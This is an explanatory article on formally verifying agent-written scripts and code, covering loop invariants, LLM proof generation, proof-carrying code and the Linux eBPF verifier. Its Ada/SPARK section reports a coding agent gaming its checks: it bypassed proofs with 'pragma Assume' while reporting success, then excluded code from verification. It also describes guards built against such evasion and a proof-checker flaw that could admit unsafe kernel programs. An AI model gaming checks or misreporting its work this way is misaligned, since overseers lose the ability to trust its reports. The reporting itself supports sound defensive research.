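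For version C, let `n` be the number of orders and `i` the number already handled. The invariant is

`paid` = 40 × `i` and `i` ≤ `n` ≤ 10.

On entry, `paid` and `i` are both 0. A round begins only if `i` is less than `n`, and it adds 40 to `paid` and 1 to `i`, so both parts of the invariant still hold afterward. At the start of each round, `i` is at most 9, so the script has paid at most $360 before each refund and at most $400 after it.

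Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks such proofs by turning the conditions into formulas for Z3. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to `n`. With the invariants `0 <= i <= n` and `s == i * (i + 1) / 2`, Dafny proves that the sum is `n * (n + 1) / 2` for every non-negative `n`. The Python package `provably` proved the same formula by unrolling the loop, but only for `n` up to 10.

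### True but not inductive

A statement can be true in every round but not inductive, meaning that it fails the preservation check. In version C, `paid` ≤ 500 is such a statement. The check assumes only that the invariant holds at the start of a round, so it must allow for a state in which `i` is 3, `n` is 10 and `paid` is 480. Another $40 refund would then bring the total to $520. No run reaches this state, since three refunds come to $120, but `paid` ≤ 500 doesn't rule it out.

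Strengthening the invariant with `paid` = 40 × `i` and `i` ≤ `n` ≤ 10 excludes the impossible state, so the proof succeeds. Although the stronger invariant claims more, it is easier to prove because the checker can assume more at the start of each round.

An invariant can also be too strong. The correct bound for version C is `i` ≤ `n`, even though the loop body runs only when `i` < `n`. King and Koutavas show that a strict bound of this kind fails on entry if the list is empty, and after the last iteration, when `i` equals `n`.

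### Proving that a loop ends

A proof that a loop ends usually relies on a ranking function, a whole-number quantity that is never negative and gets smaller in every round. In version C, `n - i` is a ranking function because it starts at 10 or less and falls by one each round. Dafny requires such a proof for every loop by default.

If version D receives a finished list of complaints, the number still to be processed is a ranking function, however long the list. But if customers can keep sending complaints while the script runs, the loop may never end, so no ranking function exists. The money left in the budget, `500 - total`, isn't a ranking function either, because it stays the same whenever the script refuses a complaint. If the shop made the script stop after 1,000 complaints, the number left before the cut-off would be a ranking function. The refund limit holds in all these cases, because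 its proof doesn't depend on the loop ending.

### Searching for invariants

Checking an invariant is easier than finding one because the three conditions contain no loop. For a script that only adds and compares amounts, a solver can usually check them quickly. Finding an invariant is undecidable in general, so every search method fails on some loops.

One way to find an invariant is to fix its form and solve for the constants. For version C, the template could be `paid` = *a* × `i` + *b*. The entry condition requires *b* = 0, since `paid` and `i` both start at 0. Preservation requires *a* × `i` + *b* + 40 = *a* × (`i` + 1) + *b*, so *a* = 40. This method fails if the loop needs an invariant of a different form.

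Other tools infer likely invariants from example runs. Daikon, which King and Koutavas mention in their survey of earlier work, runs the program and looks for relations that held every time. In version C, it would record `paid` as 0, 40 and 80 when `i` was 0, 1 and 2. A relation found this way may hold only for the test data, so a checker still has to confirm it.

Counterexample-guided refinement starts with a coarse description of the script and adds detail only when needed. Suppose the tool at first tracks only whether `paid` is at most 500. In this description, a single $40 refund might break the limit, so the tool reports a possible violation. A solver then checks whether the real script can follow that path. It can't, because `paid` is only $40 after one refund. The tool identifies the fact that rules the path out, adds it to the description and tries again. If the tool chooses facts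 poorly, it can run for a long time. For example, it might add that `paid` is $40 after one round, $80 after two and $120 after three, but never find the general relation between `paid` and the number of rounds.

One can also give the whole problem to a solver by treating the invariant as an unknown, `Inv`:

```
0 <= n <= 10                 implies   Inv(0, 0, n)
Inv(i, paid, n) and i < n    implies   Inv(i + 1, paid + 40, n)
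Inv(i, paid, n) and i < n    implies   paid + 40 <= 500
```

The first two lines are the entry and preservation conditions, and the last is the precondition of `refund`. These formulas are called constrained Horn clauses. A Horn-clause solver, such as the one built into Z3, looks for a formula that makes all three lines true when substituted for `Inv`. It may find one, find a run that breaks the limit, or search forever.

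Language models can also guess invariants, and their guesses aren't limited to one form of formula. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a tool that asks a model for invariants, checks them with a solver and returns any counterexamples to the model. A wrong guess wastes time but can't make the proof unsound.

A guessed loop invariant may be valid but too weak to prove the program correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 had up to five attempts at each of 106 C programs. It produced valid invariants for 75 of them, but one verifier proved only 22 programs correct with these invariants, and another only 36.

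### What models can prove now

Languages for verified code differ in how much of the proof the programmer has to write. In Dafny, and in Verus, a verifier for Rust, the programmer adds invariants and other hints, and a solver handles the rest of the proof. In Lean, as *P³* (2026) explains, the programmer has to supply an explicit proof, although Lean's automation can fill in many of the steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof.

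Several groups tested models on such work in 2026. Breen and colleagues had models restore invariants removed from existing Dafny programs and write new programs with their proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole Lean repositories with several modules. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated competition programs from Rust into Lean and had agents prove them correct. King and Koutavas trained models small enough to run on consumer hardware.

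| Study | Task | Benchmark | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breen and colleagues | Restore invariants and other hints | 782 Dafny programs | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues | Write program and proof | 250 competition problems in Dafny | 56.4% |
| Ye and colleagues | Write and prove all the code | 43 Lean repositories | 27 completed |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Prove existing code correct | 1,325 theorems about 1,007 Rust programs | All proved |
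| King and Koutavas | Write invariants with a small model | 472 Dafny programs | 54.4% |

The Rust result shows how quickly models have improved at writing proofs. When the VeriContest benchmark came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 did best of ten leading models, writing accepted Verus proofs for 13.95% of the problems. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every theorem in Lean, at a median time of 3.4 minutes and a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt per problem while the agents could revise their proofs up to 40 times. But when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, it solved 49. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed.

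One of these programs reverses the digits of a number. Its loop moves digits one at a time from `cur` to `res`. The agent's invariant is that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current state leads to the right answer. The benchmark's own proof, which the agents never had access to, uses nearly the same invariant, plus a bound that the agent didn't need.

The small models matter for an organization that doesn't want to send its code to an outside company. King and Koutavas took correct invariants from 1,600 programs, damaged them, for example by replacing `<=` with `<`, and trained models to repair them using Dafny's error messages. The training data also included programs with a missing invariant. Given one attempt per method, one model succeeded on 53.6% of programs after this training, up from 9.3%.

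Larger projects are harder to verify. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications in the Lean repositories but completed only 27 repositories. Ye and colleagues report that the unproved specifications in a repository often depended on the same few missing invariants. Newer models have come out since that study. Version D needs only a two-part invariant, so finding invariants is unlikely to be the main obstacle for scripts like the shop's.

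A verifier can also accept most programs while proving very little about them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified code and ran it on 164 simple programming problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. For the rest, Dafny had proved that the programs would end and avoid certain errors, but often nothing about whether they gave the right result. Attaching the refund limit to `refund` avoids this problem, because whoever writes a script can't leave the limit out.

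### Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code relies on the fact that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating-system kernel that has to run machine code from an untrusted program. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the programmer sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the code without further checks.

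The procedure works as follows:

1. The author computes a formula, called the verification condition, from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code is safe.
2. The author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
3. The recipient computes the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.

Since the recipient computes the formula itself, an attacker can't substitute an easier one. Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the scheme needs no signatures. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and if the check still succeeds, the altered code is also safe.

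Every loop must come with an invariant, so that the recipient can compute the formula in a single pass through the code. In Necula's example, a machine-code loop adds up the integers in a list. Its invariant is that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. This is enough to prove that the code never reads memory it shouldn't, but not that the sum is correct.

Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, short programs without loops that select which network traffic to pass on. Checking a proof took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. Generating one took about 5 to 10 seconds when their prover needed no help, but the prover sometimes got stuck until a person supplied a fact about arithmetic. They considered generating proofs the main practical difficulty.

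The recipient has to trust the policy and the checker, so a small checker helps. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) reduced the trusted code to under 2,700 lines, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for the Java systems of the time. In *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, the proofs added 10% to 40% to the size of the code. Researchers have since applied the same split between producing a proof and checking it to the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier.

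### Proofs for generated scripts

Language models have revived the idea, because a model can write both the code and the proof. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes proof-carrying code completions for users who know nothing about formal proof. The user chooses safety properties from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`". The system turns them into preconditions on every function that can access files, and a model writes Dafny code that has to meet them. If verification fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, with a limit of five attempts in total.

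In their one case study, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write code that appends an externally supplied file name to a fixed folder path. Its Python code would accept `../../etc/passwd` and so reach a file outside the folder, but its Dafny version passed on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents. The researchers had translated the chosen properties into preconditions by hand, and a single small task shows only that the approach can work.

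GPT-4 met the requirement by giving its function preconditions that exclude dangerous paths. That is reasonable for a function inside a larger verified program, because Dafny will check every caller. But if the shop runs a script directly, there is no verified caller. A model could "prove" almost any refund script safe by adding the precondition that every order is for less than a dollar. The shop must therefore decide what a script may assume and reject scripts that assume anything more.

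In this design, the recipient runs Dafny and its solver again instead of checking a finished proof. ClauZ3, the checker for Python scripts written by agents, does the same. ClauZ3's *Background And Related Work* describes checkable proofs supplied by the agent as a natural next step. Until agents supply such proofs, the recipient can still verify a script before running it, but has to trust much more code than Necula's checker contained.

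*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to supply a proof before each tool call instead of one proof for a whole script. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit no more than €2,000, including fees. Before each booking, the system computes what the agent must prove, and a small checker accepts or rejects the agent's Lean proof. The contract serves as a loop invariant because it holds at the start and every call must preserve it.

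This gives the agent more freedom because it can change its plan after each result. But, as with a runtime monitor, a rejected call can leave the job half done.

### The Ada/SPARK study

The largest test of the approach on security software is probably *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026). Coding agents, using GPT-5.5 at first and later Claude Opus 4.8, wrote cryptographic software and network protocols in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. An agent received a description or a published standard, wrote tests, contracts and code, and added loop invariants. The verifier GNATprove then generated proof obligations, formulas that must be true for the code to meet its contracts and avoid run-time errors.

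When a proof failed, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant, a missing frame condition or a limit of the solver. It then repaired the code or the annotations and tried again. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The agent wrote proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant, for a few facts that the solvers couldn't prove.

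GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations, covering 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations, 5,039, came from a hand-written data structure. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and the X25519 key-exchange function, the proofs show that the code computes what its specification defines. For the post-quantum schemes and most of the protocol code, they show only that certain errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, can't happen.

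Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less work than verification by hand. The estimate, which Philipp calls illustrative, comes from a single comparison of about six hours of supervision for one encryption scheme with six weeks of work by a junior developer.

The proofs missed some errors. In the SSH code, the agent swapped two fields when deriving the encryption keys. GNATprove still proved every obligation because none of them specified the order of the fields. The mistake was discovered when the program couldn't decrypt messages from OpenSSH. In another module, the agent always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Official test data for the larger versions revealed this error.

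When the agent couldn't prove some obligations in an early module, it also cheated by inserting `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reporting success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this use in the agent's written guidelines. The agent then began excluding code from verification with the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off`. Because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, legitimately needs that setting, an automatic ban would not have worked, so the project relied on written rules and human review.

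Breen and colleagues automated more of this in Dafny. Their system rejects any new file that is missing a precondition or postcondition from the original. It also searches for constructs that bypass proof, and a second model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

In November 2026, Philipp described stronger guards in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. A human and several reviewing agents examine each specification before any agent implements it. The specification is then frozen, and a program stops the implementing agents from editing it. An agent that considers the specification unworkable can report the conflict. Another tool searches the code for assumptions and skipped proofs and compares them with an approved list. A separate agent repeats all the checks from a clean copy.

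Philipp tested these guards with planted defects. At first, the guards missed two of three edits to frozen specifications and two of four attempts to bypass proof. After repairs, they stopped all seven, though the repairs had been designed for these attacks. The guards also run under the same operating-system account as the agents, so an agent that tries to disable them might succeed.

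## The Linux eBPF verifier, before and after loops

Necula and Lee tested proof-carrying code on packet filters that ran inside the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and can access all of a computer's memory. Linux now lets users load a much wider range of programs into its kernel, in a simple machine language called eBPF. Companies use these programs to route network traffic, enforce security rules and record what a machine is doing. Developers usually write them in C or Rust and compile them to eBPF. The kernel runs each program whenever a certain event occurs, such as the arrival of a packet.

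Before loading a program, the kernel runs a checker called the verifier and rejects any program the verifier can't prove safe. Accepted programs need few checks while they run, so the kernel can translate them into native machine code and run them at full speed. The verifier dates from 2014, and until 2019 it rejected every program that contained a loop.

### What the verifier has to prove

eBPF Docs' *Verifier* gives a long list of things a program must not do. The main rules are:

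- A program must end within a reasonable time.
- It may use only memory it has a right to. A network program, for example, may not read past the end of the packet it is handling.
- It may not read memory before anything has been written there.
- It must release any lock it takes, and may hold only one at a time.
- It may call only those kernel functions, known as helpers, that its type of program permits.

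These rules protect the kernel, but they don't ensure that a program works correctly. *Heimdall* (Dasu and Santra, 2026) describes nine kinds of bug that pass the verifier and can corrupt data, leak kernel memory or make a security program reach the wrong decision.

The verifier checks memory safety rather than refunds, but the shop's $500 refund limit is much like the size limit of a buffer. Suppose a program writes to a 500-byte buffer, and each $40 refund corresponds to a 40-byte write placed directly after the previous one. Proving that the writes stay inside the buffer is then the same problem as proving that the refunds stay within the limit.

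### Paths, ranges and pruning

The verifier steps through a program one instruction at a time. For each of eBPF's eleven registers, it records the type of value the register holds, such as a number or a pointer into a packet, and the possible values. According to *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* (Yu, 2026), the verifier could at first record a value only as a known constant or as unknown, so programs couldn't index into memory at a computed offset.

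The verifier now keeps five descriptions of each number. Four are intervals, because eBPF can treat the same bits as signed or unsigned and can use all 64 bits or only the lower 32. The fifth is a tristate number, or tnum, which records whether each bit is 0, 1 or unknown. The tnum 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. The verifier can use one description to narrow another. If the interval is [2, 6] and the tnum is 01x0, it can raise the lower bound to 4.

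This is abstract interpretation, but the verifier doesn't join descriptions where branches meet. If a register is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier continues with [21, 30] on one path and [10, 20] on the other, and checks each path to its end. It can therefore handle the script that tested the first order's condition twice and always paid $400, because on each path the result of the first test determines the result of the second.

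To keep the number of paths down, the verifier saves its state at certain points. If another path reaches the same point with a state that an earlier, safe state covers, the verifier skips the rest of that path. For example, if it has already checked the remaining code for every value from 0 to 100, it doesn't need to check it again for values from 20 to 30. Paul Chaignon's timeline shows that developers have refined this technique, called state pruning, for more than a decade.

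Even so, some programs have too many paths. The verifier stops and rejects a program after processing a million instructions. An instruction counts again each time the verifier reaches it on a new path. This limit keeps the verifier from running forever, but a safe program can fail because checking it takes too much work.

### Simulating every iteration

Before Linux 5.3, programmers got around the ban on loops by writing `#pragma unroll` above each loop, which told the compiler to unroll it. This made programs longer and worked only if the compiler knew the number of iterations.

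Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, lifted the ban on loops in 2019. Starovoitov's *bpf: introduce bounded loops* lets the verifier do the unrolling by simulating every iteration. At first, only privileged users could load programs with loops.

If the verifier returns to an instruction in exactly the same state, it reports an infinite loop, because the program would repeat itself. Starovoitov acknowledges in his notes that this check misses some infinite loops. If a loop changes a register in each iteration, no two states are equal, and the verifier continues until it reaches the million-instruction limit.

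By simulating version C, the verifier computes the exact position of each write (0, 40, 80 and so on up to 360). The program writes at most ten orders, which fill at most 400 of the 500 bytes, so the verifier accepts it. Interval analysis with widening rejected the same loop.

The verifier's work, however, grows with the number of iterations. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* describes the common mistake of looping over every byte of a packet using the length stated in the packet. That length can be as high as 65,535, so a loop body of just 16 instructions takes the verifier past its limit. The usual remedy is to look only at the first 100 bytes or so. Nested loops are worse, because their iteration counts multiply.

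### Loops that bring their own guarantee

Later versions of Linux let programmers write loops in ways that relieve the verifier of part of the proof.

| Form | Since | What the programmer writes | What the verifier no longer has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded loop | 5.3 (2019) | An ordinary `for` or `while` loop with a limit | Nothing, since it simulates each iteration |
| `bpf_loop` | 5.17 (2022) | The loop body as a separate function | That the loop ends |
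| Open-coded iterator | 6.4 (2023) | `bpf_for(i, 0, n) { ... }` | That the loop ends |
| `can_loop` | 6.9 (2024) | `i < n && can_loop` as the loop's condition | That `i < n` ever becomes false |

`bpf_loop` is a helper that calls the programmer's function a given number of times, up to about 8.4 million. Because the kernel counts the calls, the loop always ends, but it may take a long time. The same is true of loops in Meyer and Ritchie's LOOP language.

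A loop that is guaranteed to end can still have an unsafe body. Until version 6.7, the verifier simulated the function only once, however often `bpf_loop` would call it. Suppose the function writes 40 bytes to a 500-byte buffer and then moves its position forward by 40. The first call stays within the buffer, so the verifier could have accepted a program that called the function a thousand times. The verifier now has to account for all the iterations.

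Open-coded iterators let the programmer keep the loop body inline. Each iteration begins by calling the iterator for the next number, and the iterator must eventually run out. The verifier first assumes that no numbers are left and checks the code after the loop. Then it assumes that there is another number and checks the body. If the body leads back to the iterator call in a state equivalent to one already checked, further iterations can't add anything new, so the verifier stops. The repeated state serves as a loop invariant.

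Version D would suit this kind of loop if the script computed the new total before testing it, as the rewritten version does. In terms of memory, the program copies complaints into the buffer as long as they fit. The test keeps the position between 0 and 500, so the verifier soon reaches a state it has already encountered and can stop.

Version C is harder to verify in this form because the position changes on each iteration and nothing in the loop tests it. Since Linux 6.7, the verifier has been able to widen some registers in iterator loops so that the states converge, but it may then lose the bound it needs. In *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?*, Zingerman (2025) identified this crude widening and the lack of bounds for loop counters as problems.

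Pruning is also riskier inside a loop. When the verifier compares two states, it ignores registers that no later check depends on. In a loop, it may not have identified these registers yet, because it hasn't explored every path out. If it prunes too early, it could miss an unsafe run. *bpf: compute SCC for BPF program control flow graph*, a set of patches from 2025, makes the verifier find the loops first and treat every register in an iterator loop as one that a later check depends on.

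`can_loop` is for loops that the verifier can't prove will end, such as one that follows a linked list. At run time, a hidden counter makes `can_loop` false after about eight million iterations. The verifier checks what happens if the loop stops early, so the kernel is safe either way, but the program may not finish its work.

### Scalar evolution

Ordinary `for` loops still get no such help. According to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026), a report by the news site LWN, the verifier's basic approach to these loops hasn't changed and can reach the instruction limit where a better method would not.

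Eduard Zingerman, a kernel developer, presented a possible solution at a Linux summit in 2026. It adapts scalar evolution, a technique that works out how each variable changes from one iteration to the next. Zingerman's *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* describes four main steps:

1. Before the main check, the verifier finds each loop and the test that decides whether it continues.
2. It executes the body on symbols. If every path through the body adds the same constant *s* to a register, that register has a recurrence: after *k* iterations, its value is *r*ₖ = *r*₀ + *s* × *k*.
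3. When the main check reaches the loop, the verifier calculates the greatest possible number of iterations. For a counter that starts at *i*₀ and a test `i < N`, this is (*N* − *i*₀) / *s*, rounded up if necessary.
4. It widens each register that has a recurrence to the range it can cover in that many iterations, and then checks the body.

Consider this loop:

```
i = 0;
while (i < 1000) {
    ...
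    i++;
}
```

The counter has the recurrence *i*ₖ = 0 + *k*, and the loop runs at most 1,000 times, so the verifier immediately widens `i` to [0, 999] in the body. After `i++`, the interval is [1, 1000], which lies within the range [0, 1000] already allowed at the top of the loop. The second visit adds nothing new, so the analysis ends after two visits instead of 1,000. The analysis also establishes that `i` is exactly 1,000 after the loop.

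Unlike ordinary widening, the recurrence gives the right bound directly, even for a register that no test mentions. In version C, the position in the buffer grows by 40 on each iteration and the loop runs at most ten times, so the position can't exceed 400. The recurrence wouldn't help with version D, because its total grows by varying amounts and sometimes not at all.

Widening increased the verifier's work when the loop also changed a register that had no recurrence. Suppose each iteration replaces `p` with `f(p)`, where `f` is a complicated calculation. Without widening, the verifier tracks the exact value of `i`, so the test `i < 1000` has one possible result in each iteration and the verifier leaves the loop only once. With `i` widened, the test could be true or false in every iteration, so the verifier also explores the exit each time. The changing value of `p` keeps the states from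 matching, so the verifier still has to go through all 1,000 iterations. It therefore checks the code after the loop 1,000 times instead of once, and with an outer loop it can soon use up its million instructions.

Zingerman's current remedy is a countdown of the iterations left. Until it reaches zero, the verifier assumes the loop continues, so it explores only one exit. This prevents the explosion, but the verifier must again simulate every iteration. The countdown also affects several parts of the verifier, which makes it hard to reason about. One alternative is to widen only when every register that changes in the loop has a recurrence. Another is to discard the values of the other registers, which would make every loop converge quickly but could cause more false alarms.

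Zingerman tested the method on 6,705 programs. Of these, 382 were complex, meaning that the verifier had to process more than 10,000 instructions.

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Complex programs with more than 50% of the work saved | 89 |
| Complex programs with 10% to 50% saved | 54 |
| Complex programs with a change of less than 10% | 163 |
| Accepted before, but now rejected | 38 |
| Still accepted, but with notably more work | 33 |

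The largest reductions were 87% to 96%. The verifier newly rejected 38 programs. Five of them hit the instruction limit, and the other 33 failed early, which Zingerman listed as still to be investigated. Four versions of one program needed between 144,000 and 166,000 instructions, up from at most 27,000.

The prototype may also be unsound. When a program moves a register's value to the stack, the analysis assumes that no write through another pointer changes it there. If one did, the recurrence would be wrong, and the proof might be too. A further analysis would have to rule this out.

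Linux does not appear to have adopted scalar evolution by November 2026. In late May, Zingerman proposed a smaller change in *bpf: better error reporting when verifier hits 1M instructions limit*. Like the larger project, it works out how a program's loops are nested, but it does so to show developers where the verifier used up its instruction limit. This too was only a request for comments.

### PREVAIL

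PREVAIL, a verifier published in 2019, uses the more usual form of abstract interpretation to avoid simulating loop iterations. It joins the descriptions where branches meet and widens them in loops, so it doesn't have to follow each path separately. Microsoft uses it in eBPF for Windows.

Intervals are too weak for this approach. A packet's length is known only at run time, so a program must compare its position in the packet with the packet's end, and the verifier must track how the two are related. In Chaignon's summary of the PREVAIL paper, intervals failed on 64 of 192 real programs, while difference bounds, which record relations of this kind, failed on two. Polyhedra failed on 23 because the implementation couldn't handle coefficients larger than 64 bits, though they should have done at least as well as difference bounds.

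With difference bounds, PREVAIL took about 5 seconds and 1.5 gigabytes of memory for the largest programs. The Linux verifier needed about a second and a few megabytes at worst. The comparison favours Linux, since all 192 programs had already passed its verifier, but no kernel could reasonably set aside 1.5 gigabytes for a check. The researchers suggested running PREVAIL outside the kernel. Later changes to PREVAIL considerably reduced its memory use.

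The first version of PREVAIL didn't check that programs end. Its developers added this check in 2021 by tracking the number of instructions executed and requiring it to stay below 100,000. A loop of 1,000 iterations with 100 instructions each would reach this limit, even though PREVAIL could check the memory accesses in such a loop without going through every iteration.

Linux developers looked at PREVAIL and decided against it. Edward Cree, whose ideas Starovoitov had used for bounded loops, gave the reasons in a comment on LWN, *Should verification be done in the kernel?* (2019). PREVAIL's memory use was one, and the paper didn't explain how to prove termination. There were also doubts about whether difference bounds could handle the alignment of data in memory. But Cree liked the paper's suggestion that a program outside the kernel could supply loop invariants. The kernel would then only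 have to check the three conditions of Hoare's rule.

### Proofs from outside the kernel

In November 2025, Hao Sun proposed a similar system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). When the verifier can't prove something, an ordinary program outside the kernel proves it, and the kernel checks the proof. BCF uses proof-carrying code only for the steps where the verifier's analysis fails.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of such a step. A program records two lists of function calls in an 800-byte buffer:

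```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0) return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The first call writes up to 800 bytes and returns the number written. The second starts where the first stopped and may fill only the remaining space, so it can't go past the end. But the verifier tracks the starting position and the length as separate intervals, both [0, 800]. It adds them, gets [0, 1600] and rejects the program. Intervals failed on the original version D for the same reason.

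With BCF, the verifier instead looks back at the instructions that produced the two values and writes down exact formulas for them. It then asks whether the program could reach this point and break the rule:

0 ≤ `usize` ≤ 800 and `usize` + (800 − `usize`) > 800.

The kernel pauses the check and sends this condition to an SMT solver outside the kernel. The solver finds that no value satisfies it and returns a 33-step proof. If the kernel's proof checker accepts the proof, the verifier continues. The kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, and not the solver, which has more than 500,000.

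Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* reports that BCF accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under three seconds. Many of the 512 were the same source programs compiled with different settings. Starovoitov pointed out that many of the failures looked alike, and Sun agreed that the collection method limited their variety. The results therefore show that BCF can resolve most false alarms of certain kinds, but they don't measure how often developers run into them.

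BCF doesn't yet reduce the work of checking loops, but Sun outlines how it could. A program outside the kernel would work out in advance which states can occur at the top of each loop. The kernel would check the body once for each of these states and confirm that they cover the results, requesting a proof if necessary. This would be a practical version of Cree's loop invariants.

Moving the search for proofs out of the kernel makes the proof checker critical. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while trying to prove it correct. In some steps, the checker accepted the proof's stated conclusion without verifying it. One rule compared products as if numbers could grow without limit. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so the rule can prove a false statement, and any conclusion follows from a false statement. The researchers used this flaw to build a 13-step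 proof that the checker accepted for every condition. An attacker could use such a proof to load an unsafe program into the kernel.

Their replacement, Keel, is proved in Lean to accept a certificate only if the condition is impossible, and to use limited time and memory. AI tools helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. On 1,588 program files, Keel reached the same verdicts as BCF's checker and was 1.3 times faster. Cai and colleagues still had to add BCF to the kernel themselves, so it was apparently not part of standard Linux a year after Sun's proposal. Certificates for eBPF came up again at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026, where the speakers described the format and who would maintain it as open research questions.

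### Verifying the verifier's arithmetic

The verifier's existing range analysis has to be correct too. A tool called Agni checks it by translating the kernel's C code into formulas. For each operation, it uses an SMT solver to search for input values whose result falls outside the range the verifier computes. If there are none, the verifier's rule for that operation is sound.

Agni has proved this for arithmetic and conditional jumps up to a test version of Linux 7.1, according to *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026). Agni is now part of the automatic tests for changes to the verifier. Researchers have also used the proof assistant Rocq to verify individual operations. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes a new tnum multiplication rule, which Linux adopted in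 version 6.18.

Agni's proof does not cover pruning, where different errors can arise. It also missed a problem with branches that no run can take. Suppose the verifier has the interval [0, 15] for a register, while the tnum shows that the value is exactly 15. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the interval, so it explored the impossible branch and changed the interval to [0, 10]. When it combined this with the tnum, the lower bound became 15 and the upper bound stayed at 10. The verifier detected that the bounds were inconsistent, but it discarded all its information about the register and continued instead of dropping the branch.

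No actual value reaches such a branch, so Agni found no counterexample and the problem didn't let unsafe programs through. But the verifier wasted work on impossible branches and sometimes rejected programs because of them. In one case, after a machine restarted, it rejected valid programs belonging to Cilium, a networking tool, and an entire cluster lost its connections.

Vishwanathan and colleagues solve this with a function that finds the next number that fits a tnum. If the interval is [5, 11] and the tnum allows only 4 and 12, the next number after 5 that fits the tnum is 12, which is above the interval. No value fits both descriptions, so the verifier can drop the branch. Checking for this after each test made verification 1.48% slower on average. Linux has adopted the function itself, and its developers use it to tighten bounds.

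### Coding agents as authors

Agents may soon write many eBPF programs. In *shirudo*, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) propose using eBPF to protect running systems from newly discovered security holes, since replacing the kernel on a large fleet of machines takes a long time. They think an AI agent working closely with a human operator is the natural author of such patches. The verifier would keep a faulty patch from corrupting the kernel's memory or running forever, but it wouldn't show that the patch closes the hole or that it leaves legitimate traffic alone.

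Agents also have to get their programs past the verifier, and its error messages often don't help. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections that developers had encountered or that came from the kernel's own tests. In 191 cases the program had a bug. In the other 44 the source code was correct, and the rejection was caused by the compiler (18), the system's setup (14) or the verifier's limits (12). Better proofs could therefore have helped with perhaps 30 of the 235.

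An error message identifies the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the cause is often earlier. For example, a program may check that a pointer is within a packet, and the compiler may then rearrange the code so that the verifier no longer recognises the value as a pointer. The verifier reports the error only when the program uses that value. Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the program lost the property it needed.

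They then gave three language models 75 faulty programs to repair, with one attempt each. A repair counted only if the program passed both the verifier and tests of its behavior, since a model could otherwise satisfy the verifier by deleting the rejected code. With the raw log, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 programs, GLM 5.2 repaired 28, and a much smaller model repaired none. With bpfix's explanation instead of the log, the numbers rose to 38, 38 and 8. These aren't the strongest models of late 2026, but all three did better with an explanation of where the proof had failed.

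## Types and capabilities that limit what a script can do

A type checker is fast because it goes through a loop's body once, however many times the loop will run, while the Linux verifier may simulate a loop a thousand times before it accepts a program. But ordinary types can express only fairly weak policies.

### One check for every round

A type describes the values an expression can have, such as `Int` for a whole number or `List[Order]` for a list of orders. *First-Class Refinement Types for Scala* (Bovel, Kunčak and Odersky, 2026) uses a rule that can check a loop regardless of how many rounds it runs. The checker assumes that the loop's variables have type *A* at the start of a round, then confirms that the body either ends the loop with a result of type *B* or produces new values of type *A* for the next round. If the starting values also have type *A*, every round begins with values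 of that type, so the type acts as a loop invariant.

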